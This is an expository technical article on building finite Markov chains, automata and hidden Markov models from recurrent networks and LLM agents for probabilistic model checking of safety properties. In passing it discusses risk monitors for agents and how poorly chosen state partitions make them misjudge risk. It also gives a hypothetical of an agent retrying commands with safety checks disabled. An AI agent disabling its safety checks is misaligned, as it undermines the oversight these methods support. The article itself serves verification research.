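# Finite Markov models of recurrent networks and language-model agents

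## How a neural sequence model becomes a finite Markov model

A finite Markov model is a short list of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. Engineers use such models to study network protocols, embedded devices and software reliability. Researchers also fit them to neural systems that process sequences, such as recurrent networks, which take in speech or text piece by piece, and large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These systems also include agents, which are programs in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command, and receives the results.

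Researchers reduce a large network to a small Markov chain because the network has too many internal configurations to list, while standard algorithms can compute exactly how likely a chain with a few dozen states is to reach an undesirable state. That probability is exact only for the chain. How well it applies to the original system depends on how the chain was built, which starts with choosing what counts as a state.

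### What counts as the state

A state, in the sense needed here, is everything about the present that bears on what happens next. Recurrent networks have an obvious candidate. At each step the network combines its previous hidden vector $h_{t-1}$, a long list of numbers, with the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Earlier inputs matter only through $h_{t-1}$. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), which presents a testing tool for speech-recognition networks, starts the vector at zero and records the vectors that follow as the trace of a run. The network does not generate its next input, which comes from a speaker, so *DeepCruiser* treats the input as a choice from outside. This gives a Markov decision process (defined below) rather than a Markov chain.

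A language model does supply its own next input. It takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the surrounding program draws one, appends it and calls the model again. The model accepts at most $K$ tokens, its context window, and in the simplest scheme the oldest token drops out when the window is full. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that this loop is exactly a Markov chain if the state is the whole token sequence in the window. The Markov property requires that

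$$P(X_{n+1}=x \mid X_n, \dots, X_1) = P(X_{n+1}=x \mid X_n),$$

and here it holds almost by definition, since the state contains everything the model receives. The price is the number of states. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens there are $T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$ of them. Two tokens and a window of three give 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues computed the full 14-by-14 table for a toy model of that size. For GPT-3 they put the number of non-zero entries at about $10^{9632}$. The difficulty begins when one tries to shrink this.

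Some researchers use the model's internal activations instead. For Llama-7b, *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes 4,096 numbers from each of 32 blocks, giving a vector of 131,072 numbers per token. This vector resembles the hidden vector of a recurrent network, but it does not hold everything that affects the vector at the next token, because the attention mechanism also uses information from every earlier token in the window.

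An agent runs the model inside a further loop of planning, acting and observing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times in one turn. Codex keeps each request to the model stateless, so the prompt must contain any information about earlier steps that the model needs.

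An agent's complete state is the prompt plus the environment, because tool calls change files on the machine and the same prompt can have different consequences depending on what those files contain. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so an outsider with the full log cannot read everything the agent carries forward. Any finite model of an agent leaves out nearly all of its state.

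### Five kinds of finite model

A coding agent can be drawn as a diagram of four states joined by arrows. In *work* the agent is making progress, in *error* a tool call has just failed, in *done* the run has ended harmlessly, and in *unsafe* the agent has done something forbidden, such as deleting files outside its project. The kinds of model in this literature differ mainly in the labels on the arrows.

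In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), each arrow has a symbol but no probability, and each circle has exactly one outgoing arrow per symbol. The symbols might be *ok* and *fail* for the result of a tool call. The automaton accepts a string of symbols if the path ends in a circle marked as accepting, and rejects it otherwise. Recurrent networks trained to recognise a formal language also accept or reject strings, so *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) could compare their hidden states with the states of an automaton.

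A weighted automaton adds a number to each transition. The value of a string is the product of the numbers along its path, or the sum of these products if it has several paths. With suitable numbers, this value is a probability. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) extracts probabilistic automata of this kind from sentiment-analysis networks.

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is the same drawing without the symbols, where the probabilities leaving each circle add up to 1. The textbook definition by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker has four parts: a set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities, and a labelling that lists the facts true in each state. Queries refer to these labels.

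In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent chooses an action before each random transition. In the *error* state, it might retry or give up, and each action has its own distribution over next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing the policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain, which Gross et al. (2026) call an induced chain in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*.

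In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the chain moves between states as before, but an observer sees only a symbol emitted at each step, such as a line in a log, and several states may emit the same symbol. Song and colleagues fit both DTMCs and HMMs to language models. They fit the HMMs with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden path from the current probabilities and re-estimating the probabilities from that path.

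### From recorded runs to a chain

Most work in this field follows the same four steps: record runs, map each concrete state to an abstract one, count the transitions between abstract states, and query the resulting Markov model.

Recording means saving a network's hidden vectors while it processes data, or logging an agent's steps and how each run ended. The choice of inputs affects the result, because behaviour that never occurs in the recordings has no transition in the model unless the analyst adds one by hand. Du and colleagues prefer to use the network's own training data because they think it best reflects the network's internal dynamics.

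The mapping builds its abstract states from one of two sources. The first is the hidden vectors. The first step is usually principal component analysis, which keeps the $k$ directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. Du and colleagues then divide each direction into $m$ equal intervals, which produces a grid of $m^k$ cells, each an abstract state. With ten intervals, three directions give a thousand cells and ten directions give ten billion. *DeepSeer* (2023), a tool for debugging recurrent networks, groups the vectors into clusters instead, both because of this growth and because a new vector can land outside the grid. Clusters avoid both problems, but they assign every vector to a cluster, even one unlike anything in the recordings. Both grids and clusters group vectors that lie close together, but close vectors don't necessarily lead to similar futures.

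The second source is visible behaviour, which requires no access to the network's internals. In predicate abstraction, the analyst writes a list of conditions, and the abstract state is the list of their truth values, so $n$ conditions give at most $2^n$ states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*, by Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, applies this method to probabilistic programs. For a household robot, the conditions might be "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". If the safety rule forbids leaving a lit stove for more than ten minutes, those two conditions are too few, because the abstract state is the same after one minute of absence as after nine.

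An algorithm can also choose the labels. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes each step of an agent's run by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and the error code. It then clusters similar steps and uses each cluster as a state.

If the recordings contain $n_i$ departures from state $i$, of which $n_{ij}$ go to state $j$, the estimated probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is $n_{ij}/n_i$. In the stove example from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), 31 of 184 departures from "stove off, agent in kitchen" lead to "stove on", which gives 16.85%. A move that never occurred gets probability zero, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one imaginary observation to every possible move. This has little effect on the estimates when counts are large, but can change them considerably when counts are small. If the coding agent left *error* ten times,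 never went to *unsafe*, and had four possible destinations, the smoothed estimate for *unsafe* is 1/(10+4), about 7%, which comes entirely from the imaginary observation.

Token-level models can be built without counting, because a language model outputs its next-token probabilities directly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) works at this level and notes that a checker can explore a chain without first constructing all of it.

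### Querying the chain

Suppose that counting has produced these probabilities for the coding agent:

| From | to *work* | to *error* | to *done* | to *unsafe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *work* | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| *error* | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *done* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *unsafe* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

How likely is a run that starts in *work* ever to reach *unsafe*? This number is a reachability probability. The 0.01 in the first row is far too low an answer, because the agent usually takes many steps and each is another opportunity. Write $w$ for the probability from *work* and $e$ for the probability from *error*. From *unsafe* the probability is 1 and from *done* it is 0. Looking one step ahead gives

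$$w = 0.7w + 0.1e + 0.01$$
$$e = 0.6w + 0.3e + 0.1$$

The second equation gives $e = (0.6w + 0.1)/0.7$. Substituting this into the first gives $0.15w = 0.017$, so $w \approx 0.113$ and $e = 0.24$. About one run in nine goes wrong, rising to about one in four once a tool call has failed.

Larger chains need more equations of the same kind. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* states the general result that reachability probabilities are the unique solution of a linear equation system. The solution is unique only if states with no path to the target are first given probability zero. Otherwise, the equation for *done* is $x = x$, which any number satisfies. According to tutorial slides for PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, the program finds these states by analyzing the graph before it solves the equations.

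Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for writing such queries precisely. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) sets out its grammar, which goes back to Hansson and Jonsson. The temporal operators describe paths. X means "in the next state", U means "until", and a bounded until limits the number of steps. F means "eventually" and is shorthand for an until with no condition on the states before the target. The operator P tests whether the probability of the paths that fit the description meets a bound. In the notation of PRISM's *Property Specification*, the query `P=? [ F "unsafe" ]` returns a number, here 0.113 from *work*. If a bound replaces the question mark, the result is true or false. For example, `P<=0.15 [ F "unsafe" ]` is true in *work* and false in *error*.

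The other operators are useful even with four states. The probability of reaching *unsafe* from *work* is 0.027 within two steps and 0.096 within ten, so most of the risk falls early in the run. An until query can separate the routes to *unsafe*. The probability of reaching it without passing through *error* solves $x = 0.7x + 0.01$, which gives 0.033. The remaining 0.08, about 70% of the total, comes from runs in which a tool call failed first.

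That suggests letting the agent give up in *error*, which an MDP can express as a second action that leads to *done* with certainty. The probability of reaching *unsafe* from *work* then depends on the policy. It is 0.113 if the agent always retries and 0.033 if it always gives up. An MDP satisfies a PCTL upper bound only if the bound holds under every policy, so here the checker would compare the bound with 0.113.

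### Three questions about the small model

These calculations assume that the table describes the agent correctly. It may not, and counting more transitions wouldn't fix the problem. The state *error* covers both the first failed command and the fifth in a row. The agent might recover from the first but, by the fifth, be trying commands with every safety check disabled. The 0.1 in the table then averages two different risks, and what happens next depends on how the agent arrived in *error*. A partition is called lumpable if the grouped process keeps the Markov property from every starting point, which is a demanding condition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for one kind of failure by fitting a second chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states, and checking whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters.

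The accuracy of the chain's predictions also matters, because small errors in the table can grow on the way to the answer. If the true probability of moving from *work* to *unsafe* were 0.02 instead of 0.01, with the probability of moving to *done* reduced to match, the reachability probability would rise from 0.113 to 0.16. Yet over 200 recorded departures from *work*, that change would raise the expected number of unsafe moves only from two to four. A chain can also predict common steps very well and rare ones badly, which is a problem when the rare ones are the reason for building it.

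Properties checked on the small model can sometimes be proved to hold for the system. Wachter and colleagues use an automatic theorem prover to derive their finite model from the text of a program, so that every transition of the program has a counterpart in the model. If the model's probability of reaching a bad state is at most 3%, so is the program's, although a failed check on the model does not show that the program is at fault. A chain estimated from logs comes with no such proof, and a language-model agent usually has no program text from which to derive a model. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) name verification over inaccurate formal models as one of the points where safety checks on agents fail.

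## When grouping states keeps the Markov property

In the coding agent's table, the state *error* covered both a first failed command and a fifth in a row. Merging the two keeps the Markov property if the agent has the same probability of moving to each state in the table from either situation. Kemeny and Snell stated this condition precisely in a textbook on Markov chains, and their test shows whether a grouping keeps the property for any finite chain with known transition probabilities.

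### The lumpability condition

Divide the states of a chain into blocks, and write $p_{ik}$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $k$. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, quote Kemeny and Snell's theorem. The chain is lumpable if and only if, for every pair of blocks $A$ and $B$, the total

$$\sum_{k \in B} p_{ik}$$

has the same value for every state $i$ in $A$. That common value is then the probability of moving from $A$ to $B$ in the small chain, whatever the starting distribution.

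Suppose an analyst has split *error* into *first error* and *repeated error*. Merging them again keeps the Markov property if both states have probability 0.6 of moving to *work*, 0.3 of staying somewhere in *error* and 0.1 of moving to *unsafe*. How each state divides its 0.3 between the two kinds of error makes no difference. But if the probability of moving to *unsafe* is 0.2 from *repeated error* and 0.05 from *first error*, no single probability is correct for the move from the merged state to *unsafe*. A value estimated by counting transitions in recorded runs would depend on how often those runs visited each kind of error.

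The theorem also has the matrix form $VUPV = PV$. Here $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, and $PV$ sums its columns within each block, which gives each state's probability of moving into each block. Multiplying $PV$ by $VU$ replaces every row with the average row of its block, so the equation holds exactly when the rows of $PV$ within each block are identical.

This requires many equalities to hold, and a small change to one probability can break them. They are also hard to check, and for a neural network, nobody has the table needed to check them. *An Eigenvector Condition for Markov Chain Lumpability*, a technical note, describes the usual conditions on the table as difficult to verify when the table is large, and proposes a test based on eigenvectors instead.

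Peng (1996) describes a weaker property, called weak lumpability, in which the grouped process is Markov from some starting distributions but not from others. For example, suppose a block has two states, one leading straight to *done* and the other straight to *unsafe*, and each run enters one of them at random with equal probability. The theorem's condition fails, but for runs that start outside the block the grouped process is still a Markov chain, with probability one half for each outcome. Weak lumpability may be more relevant to agents, since most start every run in much the same way, but it is harder to establish correctly. Peng notes that an earlier paper had published an incorrect necessary and sufficient condition for it.

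### Why cutting up hidden vectors usually fails

To apply the condition to a recurrent network, we need a process that is Markov before its states are grouped. The hidden vector may not be Markov by itself, because the next vector also depends on the next input. Suppose the inputs come from a source with finitely many states. At each step, the source moves from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ with fixed probabilities and emits an input $x_t$ that depends only on that move. The network then computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The distribution of $(h_t, s_t)$ depends on the past only through $(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$, so the pair is Markov.

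Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, study a similar setting, in which a path through a finite diagram generates the network's inputs. For networks whose updates move nearby hidden vectors closer together, they obtain a set of possible long-run hidden vectors for each state of the diagram. If two of these sets overlap, the same hidden vector can occur in different states of the diagram, each with a different distribution over the next input. A partition of the hidden vectors alone puts these cases in the same group.

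Even with a source that has no memory, the partition can fail because of where its boundaries fall. A rule that Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén describe in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* shows this with a single number in place of a vector:

$$h_t = \rho h_{t-1} + (1-\rho)x_t$$

Suppose each input is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the interval from 0 to 1 is split at 0.5 into two blocks, *low* and *high*. If $\rho = 0.4$, an input of 0 leaves $h$ at 0.4 or below, and an input of 1 leaves it at 0.6 or above. The last toss alone therefore determines the block, so the grouped process is Markov.

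With $\rho = 0.6$ and the same cut, an input of 1 takes $h = 0.1$ to 0.46, which is still *low*, but takes $h = 0.3$ to 0.58, which is *high*. The probability of moving from *low* to *high* is therefore zero at $h = 0.1$ and one half at $h = 0.3$. Using ten equal cells doesn't fix this. Four of the ten still contain numbers that the same input sends to different cells, although those cells are neighbours, so the error per step is smaller.

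Grids and clusters on real hidden vectors have the same weakness in more dimensions. Cluster boundaries depend on where the recorded vectors lie, and clustering doesn't ensure that vectors in the same cluster have the same probabilities of moving to each cluster at the next step.

### Two ways to get a wrong answer

A program that tries a command three times and then gives up has states $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and *failure*, and always moves through them in that order. An analyst whose log labels every attempt "retry" merges the three attempts into one state. Each run then contains three transitions from *retry*, two back to *retry* and one to *failure*. A chain estimated from these counts therefore stays in *retry* with probability 2/3 and moves to *failure* with probability 1/3.

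In this chain, the probability of no failure after three steps is $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, or about 30%, but the true probability is 0. The chain also gives a probability of 5/9 for failure within two steps, where the true probability is again 0. Recording more runs would not help, because the counts give exactly 2/3 for any number of runs. The chain does give the correct average time to failure, which is three steps.

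Merging can also erase the difference between kinds of run. For example, half of an agent's runs might begin with read-only access and half with write access. All of them then pass through a state called *command*, after which the read-only runs end in *done* and the write-access runs end in *unsafe*. The counted chain keeps the two starting states apart, but half of the departures from *command* lead to *unsafe*, so the chain gives every run a 0.5 probability of ending there. The true probability is 1 for runs that began with write access and 0 for read-only runs.

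This would be a serious defect in a monitor that stops a run when the predicted risk passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor would stop no runs, and with a threshold of 0.4 it would stop every run, including the harmless ones. However, the chain correctly predicts that half of all runs end in *unsafe*.

### Why the overall failure rate comes out right anyway

The average in the retry example and the overall rate in the access example are correct because of how the transitions were counted. Showing this requires no Markov assumption.

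Take $N$ recorded runs, each of which continues until it reaches a final outcome such as *done* or *unsafe*. For a state $i$ that is not an outcome, let $s_i$ be the number of runs that start there, $n_i$ the number of departures from it, and $n_{ki}$ the number of moves into it from $k$. Every visit to $i$ begins either with the start of a run or with a move from some other visit, and every visit ends with a departure. So

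$$n_i = s_i + \sum_k n_{ki}.$$

Substituting the estimates $\hat p_{ki} = n_{ki}/n_k$ and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\frac{n_i}{N} = \frac{s_i}{N} + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\hat p_{ki}.$$

These are also the equations for the expected number of visits to each state in the estimated chain, if the chain starts from the observed starting distribution. They have only one solution, because every recorded state has a recorded route to an outcome. The chain's expected visits therefore equal the average visits in the data. Its probability of ending in outcome $a$ is the sum, over all states, of expected visits times the probability of moving from there to $a$:

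$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{n_{ia}}{n_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ia}.$$

The right-hand side is simply the share of recorded runs that ended in $a$.

If an analyst counted the coding agent's table from complete runs that all began in *work*, then the 0.113 found by solving two simultaneous equations is just the fraction of those runs that ended in *unsafe*, which the analyst could have counted without a chain. The predicted failure rate therefore matches the observed one whether or not the process is Markov, so the match can't validate that assumption. Fresh runs from the same distribution don't test it either, because any gap between the two rates reflects sampling error.

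The equality no longer holds if analysts add imaginary observations to their counts, as some do. A run that stops at a time limit enters its last state and never leaves it, so the analyst has to treat "cut off" as a separate outcome. The guarantee covers only final outcomes and average visit counts, so it does not cover the 0.24 that the coding agent's chain gave for a run already in *error*, or the 0.096 for reaching *unsafe* within ten steps.

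It does not even cover the probability of ever passing through a non-final state. Suppose half of an agent's runs go straight from *work* to *done*, while the other half go to *error* and back to *work* six times before finishing. Every two runs then contain, on average, eight departures from *work*, six of them to *error*, so the chain gives a probability of 0.75 that a run ever reaches *error*, when the true probability is 0.5. The average number of errors per run is three in both the chain and the actual runs.

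Most of the questions that make a chain worth building are about time limits, risk during a run, or the route to an outcome. Answering these requires the Markov property to hold at least approximately.

### When old inputs fade

There is one large class of networks for which it is possible to say in advance what a cluster of hidden vectors stands for. Call a network contractive if, for some constant $C$ below 1 and for every input $x$,

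$$|f(h,x) - f(h',x)| \le C\,|h-h'|.$$

Feeding the same input to two copies of such a network brings their hidden vectors closer together. If copies with completely different histories receive the same $r$ inputs, the distance between their hidden vectors is then at most $C^r$ times the width of the whole space. With 16 units, each taking values between 0 and 1, that width is 4. If $C$ is one half, ten shared inputs bring the vectors to within 0.004 of each other. Vectors that lie close together, such as those in one cluster, therefore tend to come from the same recent inputs.

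Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved a formal version of this in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*. A definite memory machine is one whose output depends only on the last $L$ inputs, for some fixed $L$. They prove that such a machine can approximate any contractive network arbitrarily closely on inputs of any length, and that a contractive network can simulate every definite memory machine. They also prove that a network with small weights and the usual squashing function is contractive. Training usually starts with small random weights, so the theorem applies to networks initialized this way, before any training.

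This nearly justifies using finite Markov models, but it covers only the network, not the source of its inputs. With $T$ possible inputs, the approximating model has up to $T^L$ states, one for each sequence of the last $L$ inputs. The chain on those states is Markov if the last $L$ inputs also contain everything that matters for predicting the next one. If the source has a longer memory, the chain has the same defect as the access example, however quickly the influence of old inputs on the hidden vector fades.

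Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much of a network's predictive structure is present before training. They clustered the hidden vectors and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster in the training data. As a baseline, they fitted variable-length Markov models, which use a longer context only where it changes the prediction. They scored each model by its average surprise per symbol on new data, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is uniform guessing among the four symbols.

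One data set came from a chaotic laser, with 8,000 symbols for training and 2,000 for testing. Clusters from untrained networks scored 0.17 on average, better than the best variable-length Markov model at 0.2 (lower scores are better). Training the network improved the score only to 0.14. The other data set was an artificial language of nested strings, in which the second half of each string mirrors the first. Training mattered far more here, because no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict the next one. Clusters from untrained networks scored 0.68 and trained networks 0.52, while the best possible score was 0.477.

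Tidy, predictive clusters in a trained network are therefore not enough to show that the network learned them. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every extracted model with one taken from the same network before training, which seems the minimum anyone should ask for. Their method also avoids the question of lumpability, because it uses the clusters only to predict the next symbol, while the original network still computes every move from one hidden vector to the next. They acknowledge that this no longer gives a compact finite machine, so there is nothing for a model checker to analyse.

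### Does the partition create the machine?

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), made a more basic objection to extracting finite machines from networks. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Researchers who cluster hidden vectors group them by distance instead, which can put vectors with different future outputs in the same state. Kolen built a network of three units whose output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise, and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points stayed together at first, but by the seventeenth step some were producing A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network can reach. A finer partition only delays this, so a machine extracted from this deterministic network appears to choose at random.

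This argument is stronger against deterministic automata than against Markov chains, which are meant to describe moves that look random. Another of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and records which third of the interval the result falls in. If the first number is drawn uniformly at random, the recorded sequence is exactly a Markov chain, in which each third leads to two of the thirds with probability one half each. Chaos alone therefore does not rule out a good chain, but it does make the chain depend on the starting distribution, because a known starting number fixes the whole sequence.

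Kolen's other argument applies to every kind of finite model. A wheel with a white dot on it turns at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's of nearly the same length. The patterns from wheels of all speeds form a language whose grammar must match two counts of any size, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language moves up another class in the standard hierarchy of grammars, even though the wheels are the same. Kolen concluded that a dynamical system's equivalence to a finite automaton comes from the researcher's bias.

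He did allow an exception for engineers who train a network only to design a finite machine and then discard the network. That exception doesn't help anyone checking the safety of a system that still uses the network.

The best reply to Kolen concerns networks that actually perform a finite-state task. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows that such a network must organise its hidden vectors to mimic the states of the smallest deterministic automaton for the task. Kolen's own definition helps explain why. If two histories require different answers to some future input, they cannot lead to the same hidden vector. The distinctions that the task requires are therefore in the network and do not depend on the observer.

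Noise strengthens the reply because it prevents a network from storing information in arbitrarily fine differences between vectors. Casey's article included a corollary that finite networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations. The corollary's proof was wrong, and Casey (1998) repaired it in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen similarly conclude in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that any noise, however small, reduces the power of a broad class of analog systems to that of finite automata.

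These theorems show that a suitable partition exists when the network performs the task correctly, but they do not guarantee that a grid or a clustering algorithm will find it, and they do not put a useful limit on the number of states. A network trained on ordinary text has no known finite-state task to perform correctly, so Casey's result does not apply to it, although that is where the result would be most useful. Das and Mozer, in *Finite State Machine Induction*, built the clustering into the network, so that it snaps its own hidden vectors to discrete states as it trains. The partition is then part of the network instead of being imposed by an observer, but this does not help with a network that somebody else has already trained.

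### Repairing a partition that fails

The most direct repair is to split a block whose members behave differently. In the retry example, numbering the attempts restores the three original states and makes every answer exact. The analyst needs to know what to split on, and counterexamples can guide that choice, as in TriCEGAR, a tool that learns models from agent traces. Each split also leaves less data for each state. A state with 200 recorded departures might become four with 50 each, which makes rare moves, often the dangerous ones, harder to estimate. In the worst case, no partition coarser than the original states is lumpable.

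Adding history to the state requires less insight. If the state is the last three labels instead of the last one, *retry, retry, retry* always leads to *failure*, which solves the retry example. In the access example, two labels are enough because the label before *command* records the type of access. But if ten identical *command* steps separated the start from the outcome, the state would need the last eleven labels. With four possible labels, there are over four million such histories, and nearly all of them would never occur in the data.

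Variable-length models limit this growth. The procedure Tiňo and colleagues describe compares the distribution of the next symbol after a given history with the distribution after the same history extended one step further back, and keeps the longer history only if the difference is large enough. In the ten-step case, a version that stops at the first extension with too small a difference could miss the type of access. Adding a second *command* to the history lowers the probability of another only from 9/10 to 8/9, and *done* and *unsafe* remain equally likely until the tenth extension reaches the access label. Finding out whether real agents have this kind of memory requires statistical tests of order on their traces.

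Hidden Markov models represent such distant causes much more compactly. They also suit grouped chains, because grouping the states of a finite Markov chain always produces a hidden Markov model in which the original states are hidden and the block label is the visible symbol. The access example needs only two hidden versions of *command*, one for each type of run, no matter how many *command* steps there are. The model keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it at every step, so the predicted risk stays high to the end of a run that began with write access.

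The analyst must still choose the number of hidden states, and the fitting algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. The fitted states also may not be the network's own. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, driven by random noise, to reproduce the outputs of hidden Markov models with two to five states. The output statistics matched, but without noise every network settled to a single point rather than to a separate point for each hidden state. When noise was present, the network's hidden vectors circled along closed orbits, moving slowly through a few regions. In the models whose states formed a simple chain, adding more hidden states did not produce more of these slow regions. An analyst who clustered the vectors and counted the clusters could easily have arrived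 at the wrong number of states.

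## What finite models can represent when context is long or memory is external

Adding history to the state repairs many failures of the Markov property. For a language model with a fixed context window, a state that holds the whole window makes the process exactly Markov, which gives the finite Markov chain of Zekri and colleagues. An algorithm could in principle answer any reachability question about this chain, but whether a computer could do so in practice depends on the number of states.

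### Finite but too large to check

In the 14-state chain for a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, each state has two possible successors, one for each next token, so only 28 of the 196 entries in the transition table are non-zero.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100 tokens, about one paragraph of English, has roughly $50{,}000^{100}$ states, or $10^{470}$. A model checker that stores one eight-byte number per state needs 8 gigabytes for a billion ($10^9$) states. Symbolic methods can handle far more by storing regular patterns instead of individual states, but a trained network's transition table has no obvious patterns of this kind.

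Exploring only the states that can follow a given prompt doesn't help much, because ten more tokens allow about $10^{47}$ continuations. Keeping only the two most likely tokens at each step leaves about a million continuations of 20 tokens, but the checker is then analysing a different model, one that never produces an unlikely token.

The exact chain of a language model is finite, so an exhaustive search of it would eventually end. But the chain is far too large to check in practice, because no existing computer could finish the search soon enough for the answer to be useful.

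### What follows from the exact chain

Zekri and colleagues derive some properties of the chain without writing out its table. While the window is filling, the text only grows, so the chain never returns to a shorter sequence. Once the window is full, the chain can reach any other full window, because the network's last step gives every token a positive probability. The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each window, whatever the prompt was.

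A finite chain that can reach any full window from any other will eventually visit all of them with probability 1. So if a forbidden string fits in the window and the model never stops generating, every such model will eventually produce that string with probability 1. A safety query can therefore distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one only if it has a step limit or is about runs that end.

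Zekri and colleagues also bound how quickly the prompt stops mattering. After $n$ tokens, with $n$ at least $K$, each transition probability differs from its long-run value by at most

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in exactly $K$ steps. There are $T^K$ full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/T^K$. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 100, the bound stays close to 1 until the model has produced about $10^{471}$ tokens. To illustrate the bound, Zekri and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, a value that is impossible for any model with more than a million full windows. Actual convergence can be much faster than the bound. A model that picks every token uniformly at random forgets its prompt after exactly $K$ tokens.

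Their more informative experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Low values favour the most likely tokens. They trained a small model on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. At temperature 1, the chain reached its stationary distribution in 300 steps, and at temperature 2 it took only 30. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. The starting prompt can therefore influence behaviour for a very long time at low temperatures, and a chain estimated from one set of prompts may not describe behaviour well under another.

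### Recurrent networks that can count

A recurrent network has no context window, and with exact arithmetic its hidden vector could store unlimited information in its decimal places. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) removes this possibility with an idealisation called saturation. They multiply all the network's weights by a number that grows without limit, which pushes every squashing function to its extreme values, such as 0 and 1. They count the internal configurations the network can reach on inputs of up to $n$ symbols. If there are $2^{b}$, the network has $b$ bits of memory.

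| Saturated architecture | Bits of memory after $n$ symbols | Reachable configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Elman network, GRU, convolutional network | constant | a fixed number |
| LSTM, QRNN | proportional to $\log n$ | polynomial in $n$ |
| One layer of self-attention, without position information | proportional to $\log n$ | polynomial in $n$ |
| Network with a stack | proportional to $n$ | exponential in $n$ |

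The Elman network is the simplest recurrent design, and the GRU adds gates that control how much of the old hidden vector to keep. Both keep every unit within fixed limits, so when the units saturate, the hidden vector can take only finitely many values. The LSTM has a separate memory vector that it can add to or subtract from at each step, so it can use its memory as a set of counters. The QRNN is similar to the LSTM but faster, and its updates depend only on the last few inputs.

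A finite automaton cannot count without limit. To recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, a machine must remember how many a's it has read, and a finite automaton needs a separate state for each number. An automaton that can count to 64 gives correct answers up to 64 a's and then fails. The size of an adequate finite model of a network that counts therefore depends on the length of input the model has to cover. A network that cannot count needs only a fixed number of states, but that number may be very large. A hundred units with two extreme values each allow about $10^{30}$ configurations.

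Weighted automata have a different limit, which Merrill and colleagues show with a function that returns the excess of a's over b's, or zero if there is no excess. For strings of $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's, the function's values form a table with a row for each $i$ and a column for each $j$. The rank of this table (the number of linearly independent rows) grows without limit as the table gets larger. For any weighted automaton, the rank of such a table stays bounded, so none can compute this function, but a saturated LSTM can. Weighted automata can compute everything the QRNN can, because the values of the QRNN's counters never affect how it updates them.

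Weighted automata can also do things that these networks can't. A small one can read a binary string and output its numerical value, which can grow exponentially with the string's length. The numbers in an LSTM's memory vector can grow only linearly with that length.

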